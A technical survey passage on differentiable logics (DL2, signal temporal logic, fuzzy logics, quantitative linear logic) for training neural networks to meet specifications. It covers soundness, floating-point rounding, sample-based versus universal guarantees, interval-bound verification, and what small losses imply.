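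In a case study by Chevallier and colleagues, a medical robot has 50 seconds to fetch medicine from a cabinet, take it to a patient's bedside and return to its dock. It must stay at the cabinet and at the bedside for 5 seconds each, keep below a speed limit, and avoid a desk, a chair and the bed. The starting path is made of straight lines that cut through the furniture. The researchers sampled it at 50 irregular times, more often where it crossed obstacles, and used Adam, a standard optimiser, to adjust the samples directly for 500 steps, without a neural network. The final path goes around the obstacles and visits the required places, and they conclude that it satisfies the specification.

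This is good evidence that the gradients are useful on a complicated formula. It is weaker evidence of soundness, because Chevallier and colleagues report neither γ nor the final robustness value. The specification nests three "eventually" operators, each over up to 50 samples, so by the rules of Welikala and colleagues the smoothed value could exceed the true robustness by about 3 · (log 50) · γ, or 11.7γ. With γ = 0.1, that is almost 1.2. A user can remove this error by recomputing the final path's robustness with γ = 0, where a positive value guarantees that the formula is true.

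### Products that round to zero

Rounding can make DL2's loss zero when the specification is false, even though its theorem needs no smoothing. Neural networks commonly train in 32-bit arithmetic, where the smallest positive number is about 1.4 · 10^−45 and anything much smaller becomes zero. Suppose a specification is a disjunction of ten atoms and the network violates each by 0.00001. DL2 multiplies the ten losses, and the exact result is 10^−50. The computer stores this as 0, although all ten atoms are false. DL2's theorem doesn't exclude this case because it applies to exact real numbers, as do the proofs that Affeldt and colleagues checked in Rocq.

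The violations needn't be tiny if there are many of them. Fifty atoms that each miss by 0.1 also give a product of 10^−50, which rounds to zero. A robot that stays 0.1 metres from its goal at all 50 samples would therefore have zero loss for "eventually reach the goal". The derivative with respect to each factor is the product of the other 49, which is 10^−49 and also rounds to zero, so training has no gradient to follow.

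Changing the unit to centimetres causes overflow instead. Each loss becomes 10, and their product, 10^50, exceeds the largest 32-bit floating-point number, about 3.4 · 10^38, so the computer stores infinity. If a later disjunct is true and has loss 0, multiplying infinity by 0 gives "not a number", so the formula is satisfied but has no usable loss.

Rounding can hide larger violations in product logic, because a disjunction of false atoms can have a value very close to 1. The largest 32-bit floating-point number below 1 is about 1 − 6 · 10^−8. A disjunction of ten false atoms, each with the value 0.9, has the exact value 1 − 0.1^10 = 1 − 10^−10, which rounds to 1. Under the comparison rule for fuzzy logics, the atoms have this value when ten outputs that should reach 3 are each about 2.45.

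Other operations are safer. A sum of non-negative numbers doesn't round to zero unless all of them are zero, so DL2's conjunction keeps its guarantee. Min and max return one of their inputs unchanged. Using the minimum instead of the product for "or" would give 0.00001 in the first example, which is correctly positive, though only one disjunct would get a gradient. Adding the logarithms of the losses also works for a single disjunction. Ten times log 0.00001 is about −115, which is finite, while a true disjunct gives minus infinity.

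Overflow limits how far a user can raise k to reduce the smoothing error in log-sum-exp. In 32-bit arithmetic, e^x becomes infinite when x exceeds about 88.7, so with k = 10, a margin of 9 makes the formula overflow as written. Kogkalidis avoids this by subtracting the largest value before taking exponentials and adding it back afterwards, which keeps every exponential at or below 1.

Switching to 64-bit arithmetic lowers the threshold below which DL2's loss rounds to zero, but doesn't remove it. The smallest positive number that can be represented is then about 5 · 10^−324, so a disjunction of 65 atoms, each violated by 0.00001, still has a loss of exactly zero.

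## Does zero loss on sampled inputs cover all inputs?

If a logic is sound, zero loss at an input shows that the formula holds at that input, but not that it holds at others. Most specifications cover every input in a region, such as every picture within ε of a given picture, and a computer can evaluate the loss at only finitely many of them. Extending the result to the whole region takes a further argument, which may prove the formula for every input or give only a statement about probabilities.

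### How training handles "for all"

*Quantitative Linear Logic for Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Verification* gives the usual training objective as

minimise over θ: E[ L_pred(ŷ, f_θ(x̂)) + λ · sup over x in B_ε(x̂) of L(φ)(ŷ, f_θ(x)) ].

Here f_θ is the network with weights θ, x̂ is a data point, ŷ is its label, and E is the average over data points. L_pred is the ordinary data loss, and λ is the weight of the logical term. B_ε(x̂) is the cube of inputs that differ from x̂ by at most ε in each coordinate, and "sup" (supremum) is the worst logical loss in that cube. The supremum represents "for all" because φ holds at every input in a cube if the worst loss there is zero.

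DL2 handles both the region and the "for all" outside its logic, by searching for counterexamples with projected gradient descent (PGD). Training then lowers the loss of φ at the input the search returns.

Fischer and colleagues wanted to maximise the probability that φ holds throughout the region around a random data point. They replaced the unknown data distribution with the training set, and the probability with an average loss. Even if the search were perfect, zero loss would therefore cover only the regions around training examples.

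Some specifications define their input region without referring to data points. Flinkow, Casadio and colleagues (2025), in *A General Framework for Property-Driven Machine Learning*, train on rules of the form "for all x, P(x) implies Q(f(x))", where P puts a lower and an upper bound on each input. For example, the network in ACAS Xu, an experimental collision-avoidance system for aircraft, must not advise "clear of conflict" when an intruder is dangerously close. Such a rule covers a single box of inputs, and the worst loss in that box determines whether the network satisfies it.

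Bringing "for all" into the logic is harder. Over a finite set, "for all" is a conjunction. For a classifier with ten classes, "class i scores at least as high as every class j" is a conjunction of ten comparisons. But a statement about every perturbation of a 28 × 28 image ranges over a continuous space, which Capucci and colleagues say is beyond their current theory.

Ślusarz and colleagues define "for all" over continuous inputs by taking the input where the formula's value is worst, integrating the value times the probability density over a small ball around that input, and letting the ball shrink to a point. As printed, this definition gives 0 instead of the worst value whenever the formula's value stays bounded near that input, because their densities never exceed 1 and so the integral shrinks to 0 along with the ball's volume. In their version of DL2, where 0 means true, every such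 "for all" would come out true. Dividing the integral by the ball's probability before taking the limit would fix this and, if the formula's value is continuous, give the worst value. In 2026, Affeldt and colleagues still described quantification in these logics as a long-standing open problem, though they believed they were close to solving it.

### What an exact average would prove

Suppose we could compute the average loss over the whole input distribution exactly, and it was 0. If the loss g(x) at each input x is at least 0, then g is zero almost everywhere, meaning the inputs with positive loss have total probability 0.

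To prove this, take any number c > 0 and let q be the probability that g(x) ≥ c. Because g is never negative, its average is at least c · q. The average is 0, so q must be 0. Every input with positive loss satisfies g(x) ≥ c for some c in the sequence 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. Each value of c gives a set of inputs with probability 0, so the union of these countably many sets also has probability 0. *Single-Call Mechanisms* (2010) lists this as a standard fact about integrals.

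Zero average loss implies zero loss at every input in the region, rather than almost every input, under two further conditions. The loss must be continuous in the input, and the distribution must give positive probability to every neighbourhood of every point in the region. Suppose the loss were 0.2 at some input. By continuity, it would exceed 0.1 throughout some neighbourhood of that input. That neighbourhood has probability r > 0, so the average loss would be at least 0.1 · r, which contradicts an average of 0.

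Without continuity, the result can fail because of a single point. Let f(x) = x for inputs between −1 and 1, and let the property be f(x) ≠ 0. The property is false only at x = 0, where DL2's loss is the constant ξ. The loss is 0 at every other input, so its average over uniformly distributed inputs is exactly 0 even though the property does not hold everywhere.

The supremum of this loss is ξ, so an exact worst-case objective would be nonzero, but a practical search could miss the violation. DL2 would search by minimising |x|, the loss of f(x) = 0. With steps of 0.1 from x = 0.35, the search reaches 0.05 and then alternates between −0.05 and 0.05 without ever evaluating the network at 0. Requiring |f(x)| ≥ 0.1 instead avoids the problem. The loss is then max(0.1 − |x|, 0), which is continuous and has an average of 0.005.

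The condition on the distribution is just as important. If an aircraft controller's data contain no encounters closer than 500 metres, a violation at 200 metres does not affect the average loss.

The proof also requires a loss that is never negative. With STL's signed robustness value ρ, inputs that satisfy the property can cancel out violations. For f(x) = x and the property f(x) ≤ 0.9, the average of −ρ is −0.9, although every input above 0.9 violates the property. Clipping the loss to max(0, −ρ) at each input before averaging makes the result hold again.

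Some fuzzy-logic systems use an average as their definition of "for all". *Logic Tensor Networks* (2020) combines truth values v between 0 and 1 into

1 − (average of (1 − v)^p)^(1/p),

where the user chooses the exponent p. For every p, this is 1 only if all the values are 1. Below 1, the exponent matters a great deal. If 99 of 100 inputs have value 1 and the last has value 0, the result is 0.99 for p = 1 and 0.37 for p = 10. According to *Logic Tensor Networks*, a low p in effect means that the property holds for some x, and a higher p can mean that it holds for most x. *NeSyCat* (2026) extends these averages from finite lists to continuous domains by replacing the sums with integrals. A value of 1 then allows exceptions with total probability 0.

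### What a finite sample shows

Suppose the weights are fixed, and a tester draws N new inputs independently from the distribution and finds no violations. If a random input violates the property with probability q, the chance of finding no violations in N draws is (1 − q)^N. This is about e^(−3), or 5%, when q = 3/N, and smaller when q is larger. So with 95% confidence, q is at most about 3/N, which is 0.0003 for N = 10,000.

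This bound limits how often violations occur, but "for all inputs" means that they never occur. A controller that computes ten outputs a second handles 864,000 inputs a day. If a fraction 0.0003 of them broke the rule, there would be about 259 violations a day. The bound also applies only to inputs from the same distribution as the samples, so it does not cover inputs chosen by an attacker.

Training points can't serve as the N draws. The calculation assumes that the tester fixed the network before drawing the inputs, but training adjusted the weights to remove violations at those points. A network could satisfy the rule at its 10,000 training points and break it at every other input, in which case q would be 1.

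Reusing a separate test set also weakens the guarantee it provides. If a developer tests 100 saved versions of a network and keeps one that shows no violations, each bad version had its own small chance of passing. Splitting the 5% across the versions corrects for this and raises the bound to log(100/0.05)/N, which is about 0.00076 for N = 10,000. This correction holds only if all 100 versions exist before the developer looks at the test results.

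Goyal, Dumancic and Blockeel (2023), in *DeepSaDe*, tested whether networks with good results on sampled inputs can still break a rule on nearby inputs. They trained networks with penalties for breaking the rule, then used Marabou, a program that verifies neural networks, to search for counterexamples within 0.1 of each data point in every feature, with features scaled to run from 0 to 1. This range was small compared with the differences between data points, which on average were at least 0.75 in the feature that differed most.

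In one task, networks sorted songs into five genres under the rule that a Beatles song must be classified as rock or pop. Networks trained with semantic loss obeyed the rule on 99.97% of the songs, but the verifier Marabou found a nearby counterexample for 42% of them. With a penalty based on fuzzy logic, the figure was 29%. Both figures varied a lot between runs. In a loan-approval task, the networks obeyed the rule on every data point, but about 0.2% of the points had a counterexample nearby.

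### Why a failed search proves nothing

The loss at any input PGD visits is a lower bound on the worst loss. With an adequate loss, a positive value proves that the property is false. A value of zero only shows that the property holds at the visited input, so a violation could still exist elsewhere.

A small network is enough to defeat the search. Suppose the input z lies between −1 and 1, the property is y ≤ 4, and the network computes

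y = max(0, 5 − 20 · |z − 0.5|).

The property fails when z is within 0.05 of 0.5. But y is 0 whenever z is more than 0.25 away from 0.5, so a gradient search that starts there has a gradient of 0 and never moves. Only a quarter of random starting points have a nonzero gradient, and ten random starts all fail about 6% of the time. If there are ten inputs and the spike requires all of them to be near 0.5, the chance that a random start has a nonzero gradient falls to about one in a million.

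The loss can also stall the search. At an input where y = 3, DL2's loss for y ≤ 4 is 0 and so is its gradient, so a search that tries to raise the loss has no direction to follow, even if a violation is close by. *Quantitative Linear Logic for Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Verification* gives this as one likely reason DL2 did worse than logics with signed values on a rule with a single comparison.

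Fischer and colleagues' search avoids the problem by minimising the loss of ¬φ, which is 1 at y = 3 and falls as y rises towards 4. However, any counterexample minimises this loss. If the search stops at y = 4.01, the loss of φ there is 0.01, which may be much lower than the worst loss in the region.

The gap between searching for violations and proving there are none can be very large. One experiment in the quantitative linear logic paper used networks trained with product logic to recognise handwritten digits. A strong version of PGD found no violation near 94.3% of the test images, but a verifier could not prove the rule for any of the images it checked. Applying the 3/N bound to PGD results doesn't help, because it then limits how often PGD finds a violation, not how often one exists.

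### Bounding the worst loss from above

Interval arithmetic gives an upper bound on the worst loss over a box of inputs. It works through the network one layer at a time, computing a range that contains every value the network can produce for those inputs.

A unit that computes 1 + x1 − 2·x2, where x1 and x2 both lie between 0 and 1, is lowest when x1 is lowest, because its weight is positive, and x2 is highest, because its weight is negative. This gives 1 + 0 − 2 = −1. The opposite choices give the highest value, 1 + 1 − 0 = 2. If the unit then applies a ReLU, which never decreases as its input rises, applying it to both ends gives the range from 0 to 2. The ranges for one layer become the input ranges for the next.

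The ranges for the outputs give an upper bound on the loss. For the running example φ = (y1 ≤ 4) ∧ (y2 ≥ 3 ∨ y3 ≥ 3), suppose interval arithmetic shows that y1 is between 1 and 3.5, y2 between 3.1 and 4, and y3 between 0 and 5. The highest possible losses for the three atoms are 0, 0 and 3. DL2's total is then at most 0 + 0 · 3 = 0, because sums and products of non-negative numbers can't fall when one of them rises. The loss is therefore zero for every input in the box, and since DL2 is sound, φ holds for all of them. Computing the ranges in floating-point arithmetic requires rounding the lower ends down and the upper ends up.

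A positive upper bound on the loss doesn't settle whether the specification holds, because the computed ranges are often too wide. Suppose two units both compute x + 1 for x between −1 and 1, and the output y is the first unit minus the second, so y is always 0. Interval arithmetic gives each unit the range from 0 to 2 but doesn't use the fact that they are always equal. It puts y between −2 and 2, so it can't prove y ≤ 1.

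Disjunctions lose precision in a similar way. Let y1 = 0, y2 = 3 + x and y3 = 3 − x. Then φ holds for every x between −1 and 1, because one of y2 and y3 is always at least 3. But y2 and y3 each range from 2 to 4, so the upper bound on the loss is 1 · 1 = 1.

Splitting the box helps in both cases. If x runs from −1 to 0, each of the two identical units has a range of width 1, so their difference is at most 1. The same holds for x from 0 to 1, so y ≤ 1 on the whole box. In the disjunction, y3 is at least 3 throughout the first half and y2 is at least 3 throughout the second, so the bound is zero on each half. But halving each of the 784 inputs of a small digit image would give 2^784 boxes, which is too many to check.

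### Between the samples of a signal

STL formulas raise the same question about time, because a trajectory can obey a speed limit at every sample and break it in between.

If a signal can change only so fast, a large enough margin at the samples guarantees that the specification also holds between them. Suppose a robot's speed must stay below 10, its acceleration can't exceed 2, and samples are 1 second apart. Every moment between the first and last samples is at most half a second from a sample, so the speed can be at most 1 higher than at the nearest sample. If every sampled speed is below 9, the speed stays below 10 throughout. In general, if the signal changes by at most K per second and the longest gap between samples is Δ seconds, a margin larger than K·Δ/2 at every sample is enough. Zero loss under max(0, γ − ρ) guarantees this margin when γ is larger than K·Δ/2.

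Using both neighbouring samples gives a tighter bound. Between samples with speeds a and b, the speed can't exceed (a + b)/2 + K·Δ/2. For speeds of 9.5 and 8, this bound is 9.75, so the robot stays below 10 between them even though 9.5 is above the simple threshold of 9.

The limit K on acceleration has to come from somewhere other than the samples, such as the power of the robot's motors. If nothing limits the acceleration, the robot's speed could be 8 at every sample and still reach any peak in between.

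The margin is needed for "always" but not for a simple "eventually". If a robot is at its goal at one sample, it has reached the goal, whatever happens between samples. "Until" needs a margin only for the condition that must keep holding.

Nested operators can also need a shorter time window. Suppose that at every moment, a robot must visit its charger within the next 5 seconds, and that this holds at every sample. Just after a visit, the next one may still be more than 5 seconds away, because the requirement is not checked again until the next sample. If samples are 1 second apart, requiring a visit within 4 seconds after each sample guarantees one within 5 seconds after every moment up to the last sample.

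If a network's output changes by a limited amount per unit of input, checking a grid of inputs with a suitable margin proves the property for the whole region. This is practical when the region has few dimensions. With a spacing of 0.1 on features between 0 and 1, two features need 121 points, while the 13 features in the loan-approval task that Goyal and colleagues used would need about 3.5 · 10^13.

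### Training a network to obey a rule at every input

DeepSaDe, a method by Goyal and colleagues, proves during training that a network satisfies rules of the form "if the input satisfies P, the output must satisfy C" for every input in a box. It first uses interval arithmetic to compute a box that contains every output the earlier layers can produce. The solver Z3 then searches for last-layer weights that satisfy the rule at every point of that box and fit as many training examples as possible. The last layer is linear, which keeps the problem manageable for the solver. Since P refers to the original inputs, extra connections copy the relevant features directly to the last layer.

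When gradient descent updates the earlier layers, it changes the values that reach the last layer, so the rule may not hold until the last layer has new weights. DeepSaDe therefore evaluates and saves each candidate network before the gradient step.

The resulting networks obeyed the rules on all the data in all five of Goyal and colleagues' tasks, and Marabou found no counterexamples in the three tasks it could check. The table compares DeepSaDe with networks trained with only a penalty for violations or, in the last row, no constraint.

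| Task | Rule obeyed by comparison network | Training time, comparison | Training time, DeepSaDe | Result, comparison | Result, DeepSaDe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting household expenses | 93.5% | 4 minutes | 28 hours | squared error 30.5 | squared error 38.4 |
| Sorting songs by genre (semantic loss) | 99.97% | 2 minutes | 1.8 hours | 82.5% correct | 80.1% correct |
| Reading four digits whose sum must exceed 10 | 88% | 54 minutes | 63 hours | 23.9% fully correct | 6.6% fully correct |

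Across the five tasks, DeepSaDe took 10 to 500 times as long to train, but its predictions were not always worse. In a sushi-ranking task, a model trained with a semantic-loss penalty strong enough to remove all violations on the test data got only 4.1% of rankings fully correct, compared with 11.1% for DeepSaDe.

Part of the loss in accuracy may come from the interval bounds. If the box for the last layer is larger than it needs to be, the solver rejects some weights that would have satisfied the rule. The guarantee covers only inputs inside the input box, which Goyal and colleagues suggest taking from the smallest and largest value of each feature in the training data. A household with a higher income than any in the data would fall outside it. Z3 also uses exact real arithmetic, so the proof doesn't cover rounding errors when the network runs.

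*Automated Synthesis of Certified Neural Networks* (Zavatteri, Bresolin and Navarin) alternates ordinary training with verification. After each round of training, a verifier either proves that the network obeys the rule for all inputs or returns a counterexample. In the paper's small example, the rule is that an input of at most 0 must give an output of at most 0, but the network returns 10 for the input −3. The method finds the closest output that obeys the rule, 0, and adds the pair (−3, 0) to the training data, along with similar points that also obey the rule.

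Zavatteri and colleagues applied this method to a robot moving among people and animals, using networks with 28 inputs and up to ten hidden layers of ten units each. The loop may run for a very long time, or forever, even when a network that obeys the rule exists. They argue from results in learning theory that the loop ends with high probability, but leave bounding the number of rounds to future work.

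## What does a small but non-zero loss tell us?

DL2's theorem covers a loss of exactly zero, but training often ends at a loss such as 0.0001. Capucci and colleagues object that a guarantee at exactly zero is of little use because the loss never reaches zero in practice, and that it doesn't explain why lowering the loss should bring a network closer to its specification. They propose quantitative linear logic, in which every value of the loss has a logical meaning. But in several older logics, a small loss also limits how badly a network can violate its specification, and a few lines of arithmetic give the limits.

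### Is the loss ever exactly zero?

DL2's loss can be exactly zero. For the requirement y1 ≤ 4, it is 0 at every output up to 4, so any network that meets the requirement has zero loss for it. Fischer and colleagues end a query when the loss reaches zero.

The objection is right about other quantities. The total training loss usually includes cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label. Cross-entropy stays positive because that probability stays below 1. The logical loss averaged over thousands of inputs is positive if a single input violates the rule. An equality between two computed sums, as in the galaxy example, rarely holds to the last digit.

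DL2's theorem that the loss is zero exactly when the specification is satisfied does not, by itself, give a small non-zero loss any meaning. Suppose a logic gave an atom violated by e the loss e/(1 + e²). This loss is zero exactly when the atom holds, so DL2's proof would still work unchanged. But a violation of 1,000 would have a loss of about 0.001, the same as a violation of 0.001. Any useful bound on the violation therefore has to come from the particular loss formulas a logic uses.

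### What a small DL2 loss rules out

For a ≤ b, DL2's loss is the excess of a over b, so a loss of δ means a violation of exactly δ.

Because DL2 adds non-negative losses for "and", a conjunction of atoms with loss δ violates no atom by more than δ.

The loss of a disjunction of n atoms is the product of their losses. If every loss were above δ^(1/n), the product would be above δ. So if the product is δ, at least one atom is violated by at most δ^(1/n). A loss of 0.0001 allows a violation of 0.01 in the least-violated of two atoms, and 0.1 in the least-violated of four. For a robot that must reach its goal at one of 50 samples, the same loss allows a miss of 0.83 at the closest sample. The bound can't be improved, because n equal violations of δ^(1/n) have a loss of exactly δ.

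The two rules combine for nested formulas. In the running example φ = (y1 ≤ 4) ∧ (y2 ≥ 3 ∨ y3 ≥ 3), a loss of δ implies that y1 is at most 4 + δ and that y2 or y3 is at least 3 − √δ. At B = (2, 2.95, 2.95), where the loss is 0.0025, this lower bound is 3 − 0.05 = 2.95, which equals both y2 and y3. When one disjunction is nested inside another, the degrees of the roots multiply, so two nested disjunctions of two parts each give a fourth root.

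Lowering the loss δ helps because it reduces the largest violation that δ allows. The largest violation that actually occurs can still rise for a while. For example, if two requirements are each violated by 0.3, the loss is their sum, 0.6. If training then changes the violations to 0.5 and 0, the loss falls to 0.5, but the largest violation rises from 0.3 to 0.5.

A large loss can occur even when the network is close to satisfying the formula. At (2, 2.99, −997), y2 has to rise by only 0.01 to make φ true, but the loss is 0.01 · 1,000 = 10. At A = (2, 1, 1), an output has to rise by 2, but the loss is only 4.

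Training programs usually report the average loss over many inputs, which is weaker information than the loss at each input. With an average of 0.0001 over 60,000 images, one image could have a loss of 6 and all the others zero. But at most 1% of the images can have a loss of 0.01 or more, since otherwise the average would be above 0.0001. For the rest, φ holds to within √0.01 = 0.1.

### Other logics

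A fuzzy logic's loss is 1 − v, where v is the truth value. In product logic, losses multiply under "or", as they do in DL2. If a disjunction of n atoms has loss δ, at least one atom has a loss of at most δ^(1/n). If a conjunction has loss δ, no part has a loss above δ, because the parts' truth values multiply, and a product of numbers between 0 and 1 is never larger than any of its factors.

A shortfall is a relative error, so its size in the units of the network's output depends on the threshold. Under the comparison rule that Affeldt and colleagues use, if y2 ≥ 3 has a shortfall of s, then y2 = 3(1 − s)/(1 + s). For example, y2 is 2.94 when the shortfall is 0.01 and 2.45 when it is 0.1.

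Gödel logic and STL with exact minimums and maximums have better bounds because a disjunction has the value of its best part. If a disjunction has a loss of δ, its best part also has a loss of δ, however many parts there are.

In Łukasiewicz logic, a small loss gives a good bound for "and", because the shortfalls add up. It doesn't give one for "or", because the loss is zero even when n false atoms each have the value 1/n.

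The table gives the largest violation or shortfall that a loss of 0.0001 allows in the best atom of a disjunction.

| Logic | 2 atoms | 4 atoms | 50 atoms |
|---|---|---|---|
| DL2 (violation) | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.83 |
| Product (shortfall) | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.83 |
| Gödel (shortfall) | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| STL, exact (violation) | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| Łukasiewicz (shortfall) | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.98 |

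A bound on the violation doesn't guarantee that the formula holds, but a small enough loss on a slightly stricter formula does. Replace φ with (y1 ≤ 3.9) ∧ (y2 ≥ 3.1 ∨ y3 ≥ 3.1). If the DL2 loss of this formula is at most 0.01, then y1 is at most 3.91 and one of the other two outputs is at least 3.1 − 0.1 = 3, so the original φ holds even if the loss never reaches zero. But the method is impractical for long disjunctions because the required loss, such as 0.1^50 for 50 atoms, rounds to zero in 32-bit arithmetic.

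### The connectives of quantitative linear logic

Capucci and colleagues want more than a bound, and argue that a yes-or-no notion of satisfaction can't match a loss that takes a range of values. Under such a notion, they add, one network can satisfy a specification while another that behaves almost identically fails it. So they make the logic numerical, including its proofs.

Quantitative linear logic (pQLL) builds on linear logic, which Jean-Yves Girard introduced in 1987. Linear logic treats assumptions as resources that a proof can't freely copy or discard, and it has two versions of "and" and two of "or". pQLL gives each formula a truth value between 0 and infinity, where larger means truer. The loss is minus the natural logarithm of the truth value, so truer formulas have smaller losses. A truth value of 1 gives a loss of 0, and a truth value of 7.39 gives a loss of about −2.

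In the table, a and b are the truth values of the formulas φ and ψ, x and y are their losses, and p is a hardness parameter.

| Formula | Truth value | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| φ ∨ ψ | (a^p + b^p)^(1/p) | −(1/p) · log(e^(−px) + e^(−py)) |
| φ ∧ ψ | (a^(−p) + b^(−p))^(−1/p) | (1/p) · log(e^(px) + e^(py)) |
| φ ⊗ ψ | a · b | x + y |
| ¬φ | 1/a | −x |
| φ ⊸ ψ | b/a | y − x |

The operation for ∨ is the p-sum, which is Yager's "or" from the fuzzy logics without the cap at 1. The operation for ∧ is the harmonic p-sum, which takes the reciprocals of the two values, p-sums them and takes the reciprocal of the result. As p grows, the p-sum approaches the maximum of the truth values and the harmonic p-sum approaches the minimum. On the loss side, these operations are the log-sum-exp operators for STL with the sign reversed. The connective ⊗ is linear logic's other "and", and ⊸ is its implication.

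Capucci and colleagues chose the p-sum for ∨ both because it is smooth and because multiplication distributes over it. Their proof theory needs this second property once ⊗ is multiplication, so that a · (b ∨ c) has the same value as (a · b) ∨ (a · c). The p-sum has it because multiplying b and c by a multiplies (b^p + c^p)^(1/p) by a. For losses, this means that adding a constant to both parts adds the same constant to the result.

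### Which formula is "and"?

The paper is inconsistent about the signs. In its summary table of the operations on losses, "and" approaches the larger loss and "or" approaches the smaller one. The displayed definitions and the derivatives after them swap the two names.

Suppose one requirement is met and has loss −2, and another is violated and has loss 2. With p = 1, the formula (1/p) · log(e^(px) + e^(py)) gives 2.02, and the formula with the minus signs gives −2.02. A conjunction with a violated part should have a positive loss, so the first formula is the conjunction. *Quantitative Linear Logic for Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Verification* defines conjunction this way, as does the code listing that Capucci and colleagues print.

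The disjunction in that listing seems to lack its leading minus sign. If so, the disjunction of two violated requirements with loss 2 each would have loss −1.31 instead of 1.31, and the false formula would look satisfied. Anyone who implements the logic from the paper should first test both connectives on such a case.

### Outputs as atoms

In DL2, the atoms are comparisons, whereas in pQLL they include the network's outputs and the entries of the correct label. Output i is an atom with loss y_i. pQLL expresses a comparison as an implication. For example, y1 ≤ 4 becomes 4 ⊸ y1, where the number 4 is an atom with a fixed loss. The loss of this implication is the signed gap y1 − 4, which is negative when y1 is less than 4, while DL2's loss never goes below zero.

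The direction is easy to get wrong for a classifier, because its scores rise as a class becomes more likely, while a lower loss means a formula is truer. The atom for a class therefore becomes truer as its score falls. Comparisons between scores still work as expected. For example, "class 1 scores at least as high as class 2" has loss y2 − y1.

### Proofs with a numerical validity

An ordinary proof is either correct or not. In pQLL, each proof also has a validity, a number between 0 and infinity. Each axiom (a starting point that needs no proof) has a fixed validity, and each rule specifies an operation that combines the validities of the proofs it joins into the validity of the whole proof.

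In ordinary logic, proving either φ or ψ is enough to prove φ ∨ ψ. The pQLL rule requires a proof of each and takes the p-sum of their validities. If one part has no other proof, a special axiom gives it one of validity 0, which adds nothing to the sum. The rule for φ ∧ ψ takes the harmonic p-sum of the validities.

A formula can have many proofs, and its provability is the largest validity among them. Capucci and colleagues show that a computer can find this number by checking finitely many proofs. Their main step is to show that cut elimination, which removes intermediate lemmas from a proof, never lowers its validity, so a search can ignore proofs that use lemmas.

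To connect proofs to a network, they add axioms for its outputs at one input. The axiom for output i has validity e^(−y_i), and the axiom for its negation has validity e^(y_i). At A = (2, 1, 1) with p = 1, a proof of φ then works out as follows:

- The atom y1 ≤ 4 has loss −2, so its proof has validity e² = 7.39.
- The atoms y2 ≥ 3 and y3 ≥ 3 each have loss 2, so their proofs have validity e^(−2) = 0.135.
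- The disjunction has 0.135 + 0.135 = 0.271.
- The conjunction has 1/(1/7.39 + 1/0.271) = 0.261.

If we replace the proof of y3 ≥ 3 with the proof of validity 0, the resulting proof of φ is worse, with validity 0.133. The loss of φ, computed directly, is log(e^(−2) + e^(1.307)) = 1.343, and e^(−1.343) is 0.261, the validity of the better proof.

The adequacy theorem of Capucci and colleagues shows that e^(−loss) equals the provability of φ for every specification φ, every input and every p. No proof can have a validity above e^(−loss), because every rule corresponds to an inequality that the numbers obey. Some proof reaches this value, because the rules for building a formula from its parts use the same operations as the loss. Reaching it also requires one extra rule for the values 0 and infinity, which occur because a label gives every wrong class the value 0, which is an infinite loss.

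### What the theorem adds

Capucci and colleagues define a network's satisfaction of φ as exp(−loss), so lowering the loss automatically improves satisfaction. The same would be true of any function used as the loss, including the flawed e/(1 + e²) above. The definition therefore doesn't resolve the complaint about explanation, and the theorem has to be judged by what the link to provability adds.

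The proof rules of pQLL connect the losses of different formulas. If a proof of ψ from φ has validity r, then the loss of ψ is at most the loss of φ minus log r. For example, the proof of φ from φ ∨ φ has validity 2^(−1/p), so the two losses differ by at most (log 2)/p, or 0.069 at p = 10. DL2 has no such constant, because its loss for φ ∨ φ is the square of its loss for φ. A pQLL user who rewrites a specification can therefore work out in advance how much the loss could change.

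In some settings, provability also has a meaning of its own. Capucci and colleagues treat the outcomes of a random event as atoms whose truth values are their probabilities. With p = 1, the provability of "X and Y" from X is the conditional probability of Y given X. For a fair die, the provability of "even and above 3" from "even" is 2/3. The 0.261 for φ at A is not a conditional probability of this kind, nor is it the probability that φ holds or the distance to the nearest output that satisfies φ.

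### Which losses count as satisfied?

The paper also derives a yes-or-no version, in which a network satisfies φ if and only if the provability of φ is above 0. Provability is e^(−loss), which is positive for every finite loss, so every network with a finite loss satisfies φ. At A, φ is false but has provability 0.261. Its negation has loss −1.343 and provability 3.83, so by this definition the network satisfies both φ and ¬φ.

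The threshold of 0 comes from a setting where it makes sense. Capucci and colleagues prove that, without axioms about a network, the sequents with positive provability are exactly those that a standard version of linear logic can prove. Adding axioms for the outputs gives every output and its negation a positive validity, so the threshold no longer makes this distinction.

A provability of at least 1, or equivalently a loss of at most 0, is a more natural threshold. For finite p, this threshold is neither sound nor complete, for the same reasons as smoothed STL. The formula φ is false at B but still meets the threshold, with a loss of −0.019 when p = 10 and −0.41 when p = 1.

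*Quantitative Linear Logic for Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Verification* proves that a loss of at most 0 is equivalent to satisfaction, but only at p = ∞, where the connectives are exact minimums and maximums. Even there, its Boolean meaning isn't always the ordinary one. It defines ¬φ as true when the loss of φ is at least 0, so y1 ≤ 4 and its negation are both true at y1 = 4. It defines φ ⊸ ψ as true when the loss of ψ is no greater than that of φ. Consider

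((y1 ≤ 4) ⊸ (y2 ≥ 3)) ⊸ (y3 ≥ 3)

at the output (5, 1, 2.5). The three comparisons have losses of 1, 2 and 0.5. The inner implication has loss 2 − 1 = 1 and the whole formula has 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, so it counts as satisfied although it is false, as it does under the residuated implications of the other logics. For specifications built from ≤ and ≥ with ∧ and ∨, such as φ, the theorem at p = ∞ does give ordinary truth.

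The paper lists as a limitation that it has no rigorous bound linking the value of the loss to the specification. For a single input and a simple formula like φ, the error bounds for log-sum-exp give such a bound. If the loss for φ is δ, then φ holds once every atom is relaxed by δ + (log 2)/p. For a disjunction of m atoms, the relaxation is δ + (log m)/p.

In pQLL with p = 10, a loss of 0.0001 means that the best atom in a disjunction of 2, 4 or 50 atoms can be violated by up to 0.069, 0.139 or 0.39, respectively. DL2's bounds for the same loss are 0.01, 0.1 and 0.83, so DL2 gives tighter bounds on short disjunctions and pQLL on long ones. As with smoothed STL, requiring a margin or evaluating the final outputs at p = ∞ restores soundness.

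### One input at a time

The theorem applies to a network's outputs at one fixed input, because the logic does not include quantifiers over continuous inputs. If a search for the worst input in a region misses it, the theorem gives a provability that is correct for the input the search found but may be far too high for the worst one.

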